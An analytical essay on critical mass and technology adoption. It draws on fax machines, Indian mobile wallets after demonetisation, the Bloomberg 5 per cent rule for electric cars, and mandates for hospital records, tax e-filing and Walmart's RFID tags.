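One remedy is to give a chosen group the service free for a while. If the group is too small, demand shrinks back to zero when the free period ends, and Rohlfs calls half measures "worse than useless".

A service's growth depends on who its first users are as well as how many there are. At a price of $9, the critical mass is 10 per cent. If the seller gives the service to the second-keenest tenth of the population, these users value it at $8 to $9 when the free period ends and want to quit. The keenest tenth would value it at $9 to $10 and want to join. If they join before the others leave, the share of users reaches 20 per cent and then grows to 90 per cent. If the others leave first, the service collapses. The critical mass of 10 per cent therefore holds strictly only when the first users are the keenest.

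The seller can also start with a low price and raise it as the service grows. If the price is 20*n* dollars, it reaches $16 when 80 per cent have joined. A person joins if *n* × *w* is at least 20*n*, and the *n* cancels, so everyone with a *w* of 20 or more is willing to subscribe however few others have. There is then no critical mass to reach. The seller may lose a lot of money while the price is low, and Rohlfs warned that the cost of promotion could be ruinous even if the service would eventually pay.

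Real subscribers care who the others are. If people mostly want to reach members of their own group, each group has its own critical mass, and a seller can win the groups one at a time. Schmalensee compares this to Facebook's launch, which went university by university. When telephones were still private lines between two places, two people who badly wanted to talk to each other were enough, and Rohlfs credits such pairs with much of the telephone's early success. With a separate critical mass for each group, a small national share could be stable, which the simple version rules out.

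Products that are useful on their own can avoid the start-up problem. Suppose the service is worth 0.2*w* to each person with no other users, and other users add *n* × *w*. The last subscriber then values it at 100(1 − *n*)(0.2 + *n*). At $16 a month, everyone with a *w* of 80 or more joins even if nobody else has, which attracts others until adoption settles at about 85 per cent. At $25, nobody joins unless others already have, and the critical mass is about 7 per cent. A product's critical mass can therefore vanish if its price falls or if it becomes more useful on its own.

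### The American fax market

Fax machines are a good case for this theory because a fax machine is of little use without others to connect to. Economides and Himmelberg studied them in two papers, *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (1994) and *Critical Mass and Network Size with Application to the US Fax Market* (1995). They had data on average US fax machine prices and sales from 1979 to 1992.

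A fax machine cost more than $2,000 in the early 1980s, after the industry had agreed on a common standard. The average price fell to about $500 in 1985 and $250 in 1987. Americans had fewer than a million machines in 1983, and the market was growing by about 20 per cent a year. Demand more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988. Economides and Himmelberg report more than 10 million machines for 1991 but about 7.6 million for 1992, perhaps because the later figure excludes worn-out machines.

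They argue that the surge was mostly a response to the growing number of machines, since the steepest price cuts had come before it. To test this, they assumed that a machine's yearly value to a user with income *y* is

*A* × *y*^γ × *n*^α,

where *n* is the number of machines at the start of the year as a share of an assumed maximum of 20 million, about one for every five American workers. The exponent α measures how strongly the value of a machine depends on the number of others. Census data on incomes gave the income of the last buyer in each year. They then looked for the values of γ and α that best matched that buyer's income to the price and the number of machines.

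A buyer who expects a machine to get cheaper has a reason to wait, so instead of the shop price, the comparison uses the cost of buying now rather than a little later. This is the yearly interest on the price plus the amount by which the price falls in a year. At the comparison's interest rate of 20 per cent, a $500 machine that is getting $125 cheaper each year costs $225 a year to own early, while a $250 machine whose price has stopped falling costs $50. The cost of buying can therefore drop by more than three-quarters while the shop price only halves. This slightly weakens the argument from timing, because buyers who were simply waiting for prices to settle would also have produced a surge in the late 1980s, even if they didn't care how many other people had a fax.

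The fitted α was between 3.6 and 6.2, depending on the version of the equation. Even at 3.6, doubling the number of machines would make each one about twelve times as valuable. Economides and Himmelberg call the estimates "somewhat troubling" and mention another version that lowers α to 2.5. They had at most 15 yearly observations. Most machines in use in any year were also in use the year before, so last year's number would predict this year's quite well even if other people's machines made no difference. The results are consistent with fax machines spreading because other people had them, but they are weak evidence for how much this mattered.

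They estimated how much users value the number of other machines. They do not report a critical mass for fax machines, but their equation implies a figure for the smallest network that could last. As ownership spreads, each new buyer gains from a larger network but has a lower income than earlier buyers. With the distribution of incomes in 1986, these effects balance at about 3 per cent of the 20 million, or roughly 600,000 machines. The other versions of the equation give between 2 and 4.5 per cent. If that is right, the fax had probably passed critical mass in the early 1980s, years before the boom. But the figure depends on the same troubling estimates and on the assumed maximum.

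### Two meanings of critical mass

Economides and Himmelberg define critical mass as the size below which no network can last, whatever the price. In Rohlfs's example that is 50 per cent, the size of the network at $25, the highest price anyone could charge. At $16, adoption grows by itself once it passes 20 per cent. If a study using their definition reported a critical mass of 50 per cent, a reader who took that as the share a seller has to reach would overestimate the share needed at every price below $25.

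The definitions rest on different assumptions about how buyers behave. Economides and Himmelberg assume that when several network sizes are possible, buyers end up with the largest. The network then jumps from nothing to half the population as the cost falls past $25, and reaches 80 per cent at $16, so a forecaster would need to watch only the cost. Rohlfs assumes that subscribers look at how many people have the service today, so a price of $16 changes nothing until somebody gets the first 20 per cent to join.

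With durable goods, the jump becomes a steep but continuous rise, and the fax figures look more like a rise of that kind. Even so, fewer than a million machines were in use for several years, and buyers clearly didn't all coordinate on the large network as soon as it became possible. Rohlfs's assumption seems better for a product that customers pay for monthly, since they lose little by waiting to see what others do.

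### A temporary push as a test

Fax prices fell and stayed low, so it is hard to separate the effect of price from the effect of other users. A temporary push is more informative, because adoption should fall back once it ends unless the users who joined keep the product attractive to one another. The same applies to AI agents sold at a loss for a limited time.

India had such a push on the evening of 8 November 2016, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that 500 and 1,000 rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86.4 per cent of the value of currency in circulation. People could deposit them in a bank until the end of December, but the central bank limited withdrawals and had printed few new notes in advance to keep the plan secret. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November, though people could still spend the money in their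 accounts electronically. Cash was more or less back to normal by February 2017.

*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) uses records from India's largest mobile wallet company, covering about a million shops from May 2016 to June 2017. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account to join. Joining was free and small shops paid no fees, so the main thing that could hold a shop back was a lack of customers who used the wallet. In the first week after the announcement, the number of payments rose by more than 150 per cent. Growth slowed in January but the gains lasted, and according to central bank figures, mobile wallet payments were still growing fast at the end of 2019.

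### Comparing districts

National figures can't show why this happened, because the government also promoted electronic payment after the announcement. Crouzet and colleagues therefore compared 512 districts with cash shortages of differing severity. New notes reached the public through branches called currency chests, which only some banks operated. Cash was scarcer in districts where those banks held a small share of deposits. The chest network was decades old, so nobody had planned it around mobile wallets.

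Before November 2016, wallet use followed similar trends in more and less exposed districts. Afterwards, in a district one standard deviation more exposed to the cash shortage, the value of wallet payments rose by 55 per cent more, and the number of shops using the wallet by 20 per cent more. The difference persisted through the spring of 2017, after cash had returned. Household spending fell more in the more exposed districts, so a local boom can't explain the result.

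The number of shops joining for the first time also stayed higher in these districts. If adoption had persisted only because shops that had gone to some trouble to switch didn't bother to switch back, the total would have stayed up, but new shops would have stopped joining once cash was plentiful.

Location also mattered. Nine cities already had more than 500 shops using the wallet in September 2016. Within the same state, a district 50 kilometres farther from the nearest of these cities saw a 19 per cent smaller increase in the value of payments. A threshold model predicts this, because the same push takes a place with more existing users further past its critical mass. Crouzet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that people near the cities simply liked new technology more, but distance did not predict the spread of mobile phones or online loans.

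The effect of the shortage was also concentrated in the two most exposed fifths of districts, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from the least exposed fifth. A threshold would produce roughly this pattern, but it could also mean that people didn't notice the milder shortages.

Learning about the wallet from neighbours may not fully explain why shops copied one another. It should have mattered little to shops that had used the wallet before the announcement, yet their payments doubled between October 2016 and May 2017. In a small online survey of adopters, 75 per cent said an important reason for adopting was its use by the other side of the market, such as the shops where they bought things, while 44 per cent mentioned learning about it from friends and family.

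### How much came from other users

To put a number on these effects, Crouzet and colleagues fitted a model in which a shop compares the profit from cash with the profit from the wallet:

wallet profit = *M* + *C* × *X*.

Here *X* is the share of shops in the district that use the wallet, *M* is the profit from the wallet when no other shop uses it, and *C* is the extra profit when every shop does. With the normal profit from cash set at 1, they estimated *M* = 0.974 and *C* = 0.062. The wallet is 2.6 per cent less profitable than cash for a lone adopter and 3.6 per cent more profitable when every shop uses it. A shop that considered only its current profit would prefer the wallet once about 42 per cent of shops used it. Shops in the model also consider future profits, so the tipping point is not exactly 42 per cent.

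The model follows the data quite well up to May 2017, when adoption had risen by about 6.5 percentage points. With *C* set to zero, adoption rises almost as fast while cash is short, then declines, and ends up about 3 points lower than in the full model. Crouzet and colleagues therefore attribute some 45 per cent of the response to shops' effects on one another. That share drops to about 25 per cent if people went on avoiding cash for eight months instead of three. Their evidence is that cash use recovered quickly, so 45 per cent is the better guess, but it comes from a model with one kind of shop and one wallet company.

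They find that in a district with no wallet users, demand that depends on cash has to fall by 14.2 per cent before shops start to adopt. They estimate that it fell by 21.5 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 13.2 to 29.7. The cash shortage was probably big enough to start adoption from nothing, but the bottom of the interval is slightly below the threshold.

Duration mattered as much as size. If the government had replaced the notes within a month, as it first intended, adoption would have risen by only about 1 point. A shock half as big would have raised it by 4.5 points. For the same total disruption, the best shock would have been a third smaller and taken about one and a half times as long to fade. It would have raised adoption by 8.8 points after three years instead of 6.4. This is an argument for subsidising a network good with a modest discount that lasts, provided it is still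 big enough to start adoption.

Gains varied widely between districts. In the simulation of what happened, the average gain after three years is 6.4 points, with a standard deviation of 18.6. Adoption was close to zero almost everywhere before the shock and could hardly fall, so a few districts gained a great deal and most gained little. A single national critical mass would be misleading here, even with good data.

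### Known in advance or estimated afterwards

Researchers estimated both thresholds in retrospect. Economides and Himmelberg used sales up to 1992, after the fax boom. Crouzet and colleagues got the figure of 14.2 per cent from the way adoption responded to the shock, so nobody could have calculated it in the same way before November 2016. Baraldi (2008), in *Network Externalities and Critical Mass in the Mobile Telephone Network*, also worked from past data, estimating a critical mass for mobile phones from the records of 30 countries between 1989 and 2006. The Indian government withdrew the notes to catch people with undeclared money and get rid of forgeries, not to pass a threshold, and the withdrawal had serious economic costs.

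Rohlfs's formula can predict the critical mass if we know what each person would pay. Schmalensee objects that nobody knows this for a really new product. Survey respondents would have to judge the value of a network they have never seen. Economides and Himmelberg found the same critical mass under competition and monopoly, but *On the identification of critical mass in internet based services* argues that the point at which mass adoption starts also depends on market structure and how companies enter the market. If so, a demand curve and a price are not enough to predict it.

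Some useful facts were available before the Indian shock, however. The currency chests were on record, and the wallet company knew which cities already used its product. In *Demographics and Technology Diffusion*, Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues add customers' age, since younger people took to mobile payment more readily and gave the businesses that served them a stronger reason to accept it. Someone who learned of the plan in October 2016 could have guessed fairly well which districts would respond most. To say how severe the shortage had to be, that person would also have needed *C*, which Crouzet and colleagues could estimate only from what shops did after the cash came back.

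## Electric cars and the 5 per cent rule

The critical-mass estimates for fax machines and Indian mobile wallets came from past data. In July 2022 the news company Bloomberg published an estimate for electric cars in advance, arguing that mass adoption follows once 5 per cent of a country's new cars run on batteries alone. It applied this rule to the United States, which had just passed that level.

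*Hitting the EV Inflection Point* (2021), by Bloomberg's energy research arm BloombergNEF, had used similar language a year earlier to describe price parity. It forecast that electric cars in Europe would become no more expensive than petrol and diesel ones, before tax, between 2025 and 2027. The 5 per cent rule instead puts the turning point at a level of earlier adoption, which makes it a claim about critical mass.

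### How Bloomberg arrived at 5 per cent

By July 2022, fully electric cars had passed 5 per cent of new car sales in 19 countries, including the United States. Bloomberg found that their sales tended to be slow and unpredictable before the first quarter in which they reached that share, and rose quickly afterwards. South Korea's sales curve from 2021 looked like China's from 2018 and Norway's from 2013.

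Bloomberg reasoned that countries face much the same obstacles: few chargers, high prices, short supply and buyers who know little about the cars. A country that has overcome them for the first 5 per cent of buyers should therefore have fewer left to overcome for the rest. When Bloomberg included plug-in hybrids, which have a smaller battery and a petrol engine, early sales were more erratic and a consistent pattern appeared only at 10 per cent. The 5 per cent threshold therefore came from the look of the curves, and Bloomberg's article doesn't compare it with 4 or 7 per cent.

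Aligning the curves at 5 per cent makes them look more alike than they are, because they all pass through the same point on the chart. A curve can also appear to take off there without any critical mass. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent that rises from 5 to 25 per cent in four years gains about half a percentage point a year at 1 per cent, 2.2 points at 5 per cent and 8.7 points at 25 per cent. Sales appear to start slowly and then take off, although the odds that a buyer chooses electric grow by the same 59 per cent every year.

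The rule is also based on new sales rather than all cars in use. Electric cars were 8.1 per cent of new American sales in 2024 but only 2 per cent of registered vehicles. A threshold model depends on what drivers see on the road, and the 2 per cent is closer to that. The share of sales can also halve in three months, even though most people who own electric cars keep them.

### The American forecast

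Bloomberg wrote that if the United States followed the 18 countries before it, a quarter of the new cars sold there "could be electric by the end of 2025", one or two years earlier than most major forecasts expected. President Biden's goal was for half of new vehicles to be electric or plug-in hybrid by 2030, and Bloomberg wrote that on this analysis the country should meet it several years early.

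The table compares the actual share of new car sales that were fully electric with the logistic curve described above, starting from 5 per cent at the end of 2021. The 2022 figure is from a New York Times report cited by the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market campaign group, and the 2023 figure is from Bloomberg. The figures for 2024 to 2026 are from Cox Automotive, a car-market research company, with those for 2026 taken from its *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026).

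| Period | Actual share (%) | Path to 25% in four years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| October–December 2023 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| 2024, full year | 8.1 | 14.3 |
| July–September 2025 | 10.5 | 22.9 |
| October–December 2025 | 5.8 | 25.0 |
| April–June 2026 | 5.8 | 29.6 |
| July–September 2026 | 6.4 | 32.0 |

The Institute for Energy Research doubted the starting point, because total car sales had fallen by 20 per cent during a shortage of computer chips. With normal sales and the same number of electric cars, the electric share would have been about 4.5 per cent instead of 5.6. But electric cars were in short supply too, and the later figures leave little doubt that the country had passed 5 per cent.

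A US federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars expired on 30 September 2025. Kelley Blue Book (2025) warned that buyers hurrying to claim it had inflated the record third-quarter sales and that fourth-quarter sales would be lower as a result. Averaged over the two quarters, electric cars' share of new-car sales was about 8 per cent, the same as in 2024.

The drop lasted, however. *Hybrid sales rise while battery electric sales remain lower* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA, puts the share at 6 per cent for the first nine months of 2026, down from 8 per cent a year earlier. Purchases brought forward to September 2025 might explain a weak winter, but hardly a weak summer the year after. Cox Automotive noted that the share in the last quarter of 2025 was about the same as in the first half of 2022, the period that prompted Bloomberg's forecast.

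The forecast had gone wrong well before the credit ended. By September 2023, *Electric vehicles have gone from 2% to 22% of new car sales* (Randall, 2023) had moved the forecast date for electric cars to reach a quarter of American sales to 2026. Bloomberg's update of March 2024, reprinted as TTNews' *EVs Pass the Tipping Point to Mass Adoption in 31 Countries*, reported that the United States was at 8.1 per cent two years after reaching 5 per cent, while 20 countries had averaged 18.1 per cent at the same stage. Only South Korea had done worse. No country had yet taken more than three years to go from 5 to 15 per cent, so the United States had until about the end of 2024 to avoid being the first. It missed that deadline while the credit was still in force.

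Bloomberg's 10 per cent rule for all cars with a plug did no better. According to the EIA, the combined share of fully electric cars and plug-in hybrids in American sales fell from about 12 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to about 7 per cent a year later.

### Britain's different course

Britain had also passed 5 per cent when Bloomberg published its rule, and British electric car sales kept climbing. New AutoMotive's *Nearly one in three cars electric as EV sales soar in October* (2026) puts the fully electric share at 32 per cent for October 2026 and 26.5 per cent for the year to date.

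However, Britain has a mandate on carmakers, with an effective target of 24.6 per cent of sales for 2026. New AutoMotive credits the mandate for the growth, and the share is only a little above what the law requires. In both countries, once electric cars passed 5 per cent of sales, their share roughly followed policy. Britain's record is therefore good evidence that electric cars can reach a quarter of a country's sales, but only weak evidence that they would have done so without policy support.

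### Whether the next country resembles the last

Bloomberg's forecast assumed that American buyers would behave like those in countries that had reached 5 per cent earlier, but its own reporting gave reasons to doubt this. Its August 2023 update, reprinted in The National as *Why electric car adoption is set to accelerate in some countries* (2023), explained why the United States had been slow to reach 5 per cent. Americans spend more time in their cars and wanted longer ranges than early models offered, and more than half the market was pickups and large SUVs, which need very big batteries. These problems did not go away in 2021, and the first 5 per cent of buyers may have been the people they bothered least.

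The 18 earlier countries also provide fewer than 18 independent tests. Most are in Europe, where many share the same emissions rules and carmakers, so a good year for electric cars in one country tends to be a good year in the others.

Randall thought that California showed where the rest of the country was heading. It had passed 5 per cent in 2018 and reached 22 per cent by 2023. But its fully electric share had fallen to 16.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, despite a new state incentive (California Energy Commission, *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3*, 2026).

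### Adoption, subsidies and petrol prices

There are good reasons to expect electric car adoption to reinforce itself. Corey Cantor, an analyst at BloombergNEF, described a "virtuous cycle" in which having more electric cars on the road makes them seem normal, encourages carmakers to invest and brings more chargers. Production can work the same way. Early in its mass production, Tesla nearly went bankrupt because it couldn't build the Model 3 fast enough to bring down the cost of each car. Its executives decided that passing 5,000 cars a week would lower costs and raise sales, and it did.

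But Bloomberg also wrote in 2022 that every country past 5 per cent had government incentives and pollution standards behind it. If all these countries had both incentives and a growing number of electric-car drivers, their sales curves can't show how much each contributed.

The end of the American credit is the nearest thing to a test, though an imperfect one. Some carmakers kept offering their own $7,500 discounts for the rest of 2025, which would have softened the fall in sales, while the government was relaxing its pressure on fuel economy, which probably made it worse. Even so, American sales fell when the credit ended and had recovered only a little a year later, whereas in India shops in the worst-hit districts kept joining the wallet after cash came back.

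The small recovery since then has another likely cause, high petrol prices. Kothari's *Over 60% Of Toyotas Sold In Q3 Were Electrified* reports that the war in Iran has kept American petrol prices high since early 2026, and Canary Media's *US EV sales are rising again* links the rise in electric sales to those prices.

Electric car sales in Europe have risen during the same oil shock. GeekRadar's *Three in four new EU cars were electrified in October* (2026) puts the fully electric share of new cars in the European Union at 29.8 per cent. Nedelea (2026), in *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October*, reports that electric car sales were 61.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, in a total market that had barely grown. These figures imply that the share rose by about 11 points in a year, from about 19 per cent in October 2025. Expensive petrol, like the rain in Weber's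 example, can speed up sales even if buyers are not influenced by what other people drive.

### Which countries were counted

The rule is about what happens after a country passes 5 per cent, so Bloomberg could reasonably leave out countries that hadn't reached it. The larger problem is that many of the countries it included had only just passed that mark. Bloomberg used South Korea as one of its three matching curves after about a year of data, and by 2024 South Korea was the only country doing worse than the United States.

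An average of the time countries took to go from 5 to 25 per cent also leaves out slow countries that have not yet reached 25 per cent. Suppose ten countries pass 5 per cent in the same year, and five reach 25 per cent after three years while the others need ten. An average calculated after four years would include only the first five countries and come out at three years.

Bloomberg's rule for individual carmakers was that once 10 per cent of a carmaker's European sales are electric, the share triples within two years. Its chart for this rule similarly left out Toyota, the biggest company that had not reached 10 per cent.

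The country count is slightly uncertain. In August 2023 Bloomberg wrote that five countries had joined the original 19, which makes 24, but The Star's reprint was headlined *EVs pass crucial tipping point in 23 countries* (2023). One country may have fallen back below 5 per cent, or someone may have miscounted. A fall back would matter because the rule is about what happens after a country passes 5 per cent.

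A fairer test uses countries that passed 5 per cent after Bloomberg published its rule. The 2023 update lists Canada, Australia, Spain, Thailand and Hungary, and Teslarati's *BEV adoption reaches ‘tipping point’ in 31 countries* adds Turkey, Estonia and Bulgaria. Their 2025 shares, which include plug-in hybrids, were 23 per cent in Thailand, 22 in Turkey, 20 in Spain, 17 in Estonia, 15 in Australia, 14 in Hungary, 11 in Canada and 6 in Bulgaria, according to International Energy Agency data reported by Pew Research Center (2026).

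In 2025 these countries were between about one and a half and three years past the 5 per cent mark. The 20 earlier countries had averaged 18.1 per cent after two years, excluding plug-in hybrids, so at most three of the eight could have kept up with them. The countries that moved first were probably the keenest or the most generous with subsidies, and their average was a poor forecast for the ones that followed. Basing a rule for AI agents on the first industries to adopt them would carry the same risk.

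### The case for the rule

In 2023 Bloomberg accepted that supply problems, politics or bankruptcies could upset any forecast, but argued that its method at least identifies adoption curves "known to be possible", because they have already happened. The claim is fair, and much of the later record supports it.

In 2025, cars with a plug made up 97 per cent of new sales in Norway, 71 per cent in Denmark and 53 per cent in China. Fully electric cars alone now account for more than a quarter of sales in the European Union. Sales have also grown quickly in Thailand and Turkey, which passed 5 per cent after the rule came out and were each helped by a new model or factory at home. Bloomberg also applied the rule to the whole world, which passed 5 per cent in 2021. Four years later, a quarter of new cars had a plug, according to Pew Research Center's *Worldwide a quarter of new car sales are electric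 vehicles or hybrids* (2026). The global forecast was about right if plug-in hybrids count, and somewhat early if they don't.

The American figures also give the rule a little support. Fully electric cars have held about 6 per cent of sales without the credit, so losing the subsidy did not drive them from the market.

Countries where electric cars have succeeded can show how fast sales are able to grow, which helps a carmaker decide whether to build a factory, but they can't show that 5 per cent is a critical mass. Any country that reaches 25 per cent must first pass 5 per cent, just as it must pass 3 and 11 per cent. Evidence for a critical mass would have to include countries that reached 3 or 4 per cent and then fell back while their subsidies and fuel prices stayed the same. A list of countries that have passed 5 per cent leaves those countries out.

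## Hospital records, tax e-filing and Walmart's radio tags: adoption by order

Governments and large customers sometimes order people to use a technology. An order can come when almost nobody uses it, as when Walmart demanded radio tags from its suppliers in 2003, or when most people already do, as with American electronic tax returns in 2011. Because orders can come at such different levels of adoption, a forecaster may not be able to predict an order to use AI agents from their level of adoption alone.

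### How an order changes a threshold

In Rohlfs's telephone model, people join when the value of the service, which depends on its other users, covers the price. An order adds a cost of refusing. Let *b* be the value of a technology to a firm when nobody else uses it, *v* the extra value when everybody does, *x* the share of adopters and *c* the cost. A government may add a subsidy *s*. If the firm refuses, it has a chance π of suffering a penalty that costs it *L*. It adopts when

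*b* + *vx* + *s* + π*L* ≥ *c*,

so its threshold is

*x* = (*c* − *b* − *s* − π*L*) / *v*.

Suppose a technology costs a firm $100,000 and is worth $40,000 to a lone user. Its value rises in proportion to adoption, reaching $140,000 when everybody has it. Without an order, the firm waits until 60 per cent of others have adopted. An expected penalty of $30,000 lowers its threshold to 30 per cent, and at $60,000 the firm adopts even if nobody else does. The expected penalty depends on enforcement as much as on the size of the fine. A $300,000 fine that the firm has a one in ten chance of paying is an expected penalty of $30,000.

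### Hospitals: paid first, penalised later

In February 2009 the US Congress passed the HITECH Act as part of a law to stimulate the economy. From 2011 the government paid hospitals that used electronic health records in ways it specified. In the 2015 fiscal year Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cut its payments to hospitals that did not meet these requirements. The scheme began as a subsidy and became a mandate, though hospitals knew from the start that the cuts were coming.

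The US health department's technology office (ASTP) tracked the results in *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016). A hospital counts as having at least a basic electronic record if it has ten functions, such as medication lists, physicians' notes and electronic drug orders, in at least one of its units. The last column of the table extends the growth from 2008 to 2010 along a logistic curve.

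| Year | Hospitals with at least a basic record (%) | At the 2008–10 pace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 2009 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 2010 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 2011 | 27.6 | 20 |
| 2012 | 44.4 | 25 |
| 2013 | 59.4 | 31 |
| 2014 | 75.5 | 37 |
| 2015 | 83.8 | 44 |

The payments seem to have added about 40 percentage points to adoption by 2015. On the slower curve, hospitals would have reached 84 per cent in about 2022, so the scheme may have brought adoption forward by six or seven years. However, a curve fitted to only three years of data is uncertain, and the last two of those years came after Congress had promised the money. Some hospitals may have started early because of the promise, and others may have waited for the detailed rules.

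The health researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used a better comparison, because only short-term acute care hospitals could claim the money. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, they followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015. The yearly gain in adoption rose from 3.2 points before the payments to 14.2 points afterwards among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 among ineligible ones. The difference between those increases is almost 8 points a year, or about 40 points over five years, which matches the gap in the table, though partly by luck.

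Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledged that ineligible hospitals are an imperfect comparison because they treat different patients. Healthcare Innovation's *What New Research Says About Which Federal Financial Incentives Produce Health System* reports that they suspected the payments worked so well because of a "sense of inevitability", as many hospitals already planned to buy electronic records and moved the purchase up their list. An order is easier to enforce when it speeds up a decision people already expect to make than when it requires something they don't want.

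A further objection is that hospitals were much further along in 2008 than 9 per cent suggests. *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020) points out that a hospital with nine of the ten functions was counted the same as one with none. In the same survey, the median hospital had six functions and half of hospitals had at least seven. In a separate survey, 73 per cent reported that they had at least partly implemented an electronic record. With so many hospitals only a function or two short, the official figure could have risen sharply even if hospitals had kept adding functions at the same pace.

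As a rough check, if every hospital had added functions at the same pace, the official figures would imply about a quarter of a function a year from 2008 to 2010 and about one and a third a year from 2010 to 2015. Real hospitals moved at different speeds, and the missing functions were probably the harder ones, but a fivefold change of pace is difficult to explain by the definition alone. So the objection weakens the 9 per cent figure much more than it weakens the case that the payments worked.

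The size of the payment probably mattered. Everson and colleagues report that 98 per cent of eligible hospitals took part and received $3.3 million each on average, while 60 per cent of eligible office-based practitioners took part, with payments averaging $31,000. Adler-Milstein and Jha note that earlier analyses of outpatient departments had found no effect of the Act, and they could not say why hospitals responded differently.

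Hospitals adopted electronic records faster than they put them to full use. In 2011, 72 per cent of hospitals already owned or had rights to a government-certified system, but only 28 per cent had the ten basic functions running in at least one unit. The share with a comprehensive record, which means a longer list of functions in every unit, grew from 1.6 per cent in 2008 to 40 per cent in 2015. *Pre-pandemic assessment* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) put the share at 63 per cent in 2019, on a slightly different measure.

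An estimated 81 per cent of hospitals had basic electronic records in 2019, so hospitals did not abandon them as American car buyers abandoned electric cars when the tax credit ended. This is weak evidence of a critical mass, since Medicare could still penalise a hospital for returning to paper. Going back would also be expensive for a hospital that had already moved its patients' files. Of the hospitals surveyed, 53 per cent named the cost of maintaining and updating their systems as a major challenge.

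### Tax returns: an order near the top of the curve

American taxpayers had been filing electronically for years before anyone required it. In the *Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act* of 1998, Congress set the IRS a goal of receiving at least 80 per cent of returns electronically by 2007. About 20 per cent of individuals e-filed at the time, according to the IRS Oversight Board (2007). An older law barred the IRS from requiring individuals to e-file, so the agency had to rely on faster refunds and publicity.

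The share of individual returns filed electronically rose from 31 per cent in 2001 to 57 per cent in 2007, well short of the goal, according to Infoplease's *Number of Individual Income Tax Returns Filed Electronically*. The Oversight Board recommended moving the deadline to 2012. In February 2008 it asked Congress to lift the ban and let the IRS require paid tax preparers to e-file, according to Nextgov's *Oversight board* (2008). Congress did so in November 2009. Preparers who expected to file 100 or more returns had to e-file from 2011, and the IRS extended the requirement in 2012 to those expecting to file more than ten.

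The order did not cover people who prepared their own returns, so their e-filing rate shows roughly what would have happened without it. *E-Filing Tax Returns* (2011), by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, gives separate rates for the two groups. The overall figures before 2011 come from Infoplease.

| Year | All individual returns (%) | Paid preparers (%) | Self-prepared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
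| 2006 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 41.7 |
| 2007 | 57.1 | 69.0 | 44.7 |
| 2008 | 58.5 | 71.7 | 44.3 |
| 2009 | 67.2 | 75.4 | 58.9 |
| 2010 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| 2011 | 79 | 89.2 | 71.5 |

The e-filing rate for self-prepared returns rose 7 percentage points in 2011, close to its average gain since 2007. (The odd figures for 2008 probably reflect millions of people who filed only to claim a stimulus payment.) The rate for preparers, which had been rising about 3 points a year, rose more than 11. If it had followed the logistic curve that fits its earlier growth, it would have reached about 80 per cent. The order probably added about 9 points to the preparers' rate and removed almost half of the paper returns they would otherwise have filed.

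The order had much less effect on the country as a whole. If e-filing had kept growing as it did from 2001 to 2010, it would have passed 73 per cent in 2011 and reached 80 per cent in 2013. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes (2014) puts the actual figure for 2012 at 81 per cent, so the order brought the 80 per cent goal forward by about a year. Even the earlier growth was not purely voluntary. GAO's *Electronic Tax Return Filing* (2011) counts 22 states that already required preparers to e-file state returns, and a preparer who must e-file the state return has less reason to mail the federal one.

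Preparers complied although the IRS had no power to fine them. The agency could try to suspend a preparer from practice, but GAO considered that costly and perhaps too harsh. In the formula, π*L* was small, but so was the gap it had to close. About 90 per cent of individual returns were already prepared on a computer in 2007, and only about 13 per cent of preparers were likely to face new costs such as buying e-filing software. Preparers who were new to e-filing complained to GAO about expense and paperwork. Several more experienced preparers had the same trouble at first but later found that e-filing saved them time.

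The wording of the law also limited its effect. It applied to preparers who "file" returns, and the IRS, which wrote the regulations, decided that a preparer who gives a client a finished paper return to post has not filed it. The agency therefore cut its e-filing forecast for 2011 from 82 to 75 per cent and for 2012 from 84 to 77 per cent. The actual figures, 79 and 81 per cent, fell between the old and new forecasts. The IRS's two-year projections had recently been within about 2.5 per cent of the true number on average, so the law's wording made adoption harder to forecast than usual.

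### Walmart's radio tags

On 11 June 2003 Linda Dillman, Walmart's chief information officer, announced that the company's 100 largest suppliers would have to put radio tags (RFID) on every pallet and case they sent to its distribution centres from January 2005. The tags carry a chip and an antenna, and a reader at a warehouse door can identify a whole pallet without anyone pointing a scanner at it. Roberti (2003), in *RFID*, expected the requirement to give the technology its first broad, real-world test.

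Walmart first widened the order and then narrowed it. In August 2003 a spokesman said all suppliers would be tagging by the end of 2006. According to a timeline by the trade publication SCDigest, Walmart said in November that the January 2005 requirement covered only goods bound for three distribution centres in Texas. It then negotiated with each supplier separately. Pharma Manufacturing's *Has Wal-Mart Gone Soft?* describes a wide range of agreements, including one with a large supplier that would tag more than 700 products.

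Most suppliers agreed to far less. In eWeek's *Wal-Mart Gives Suppliers RFID Holiday Gift*, the analyst Romanow predicted that almost every supplier would technically comply, usually by tagging two to ten products, some of them the same item in different colours or flavours. Walmart said that suppliers tagged 65 per cent of their products on average, but Romanow thought small suppliers and volunteers had inflated that figure. A survey of whether suppliers used radio tags at all would have shown nearly complete adoption.

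Suppliers were slow because they paid for the tags while Walmart got most of the benefit. eWeek's *Grasping Product Movement, Tighter Collaboration with RFID* reports an industry study in which about 40 per cent of the top 100 suppliers spent $1 million to $2 million each to prepare. Tagging goods at the factory might have let suppliers track their own stock, but the research firm Forrester estimated that this could cost more than $100 million in some cases. Forrester expected most suppliers to "slap and ship" instead, sticking tags on cases just before shipping. Tags applied this late are of almost no use to suppliers in their own warehouses.

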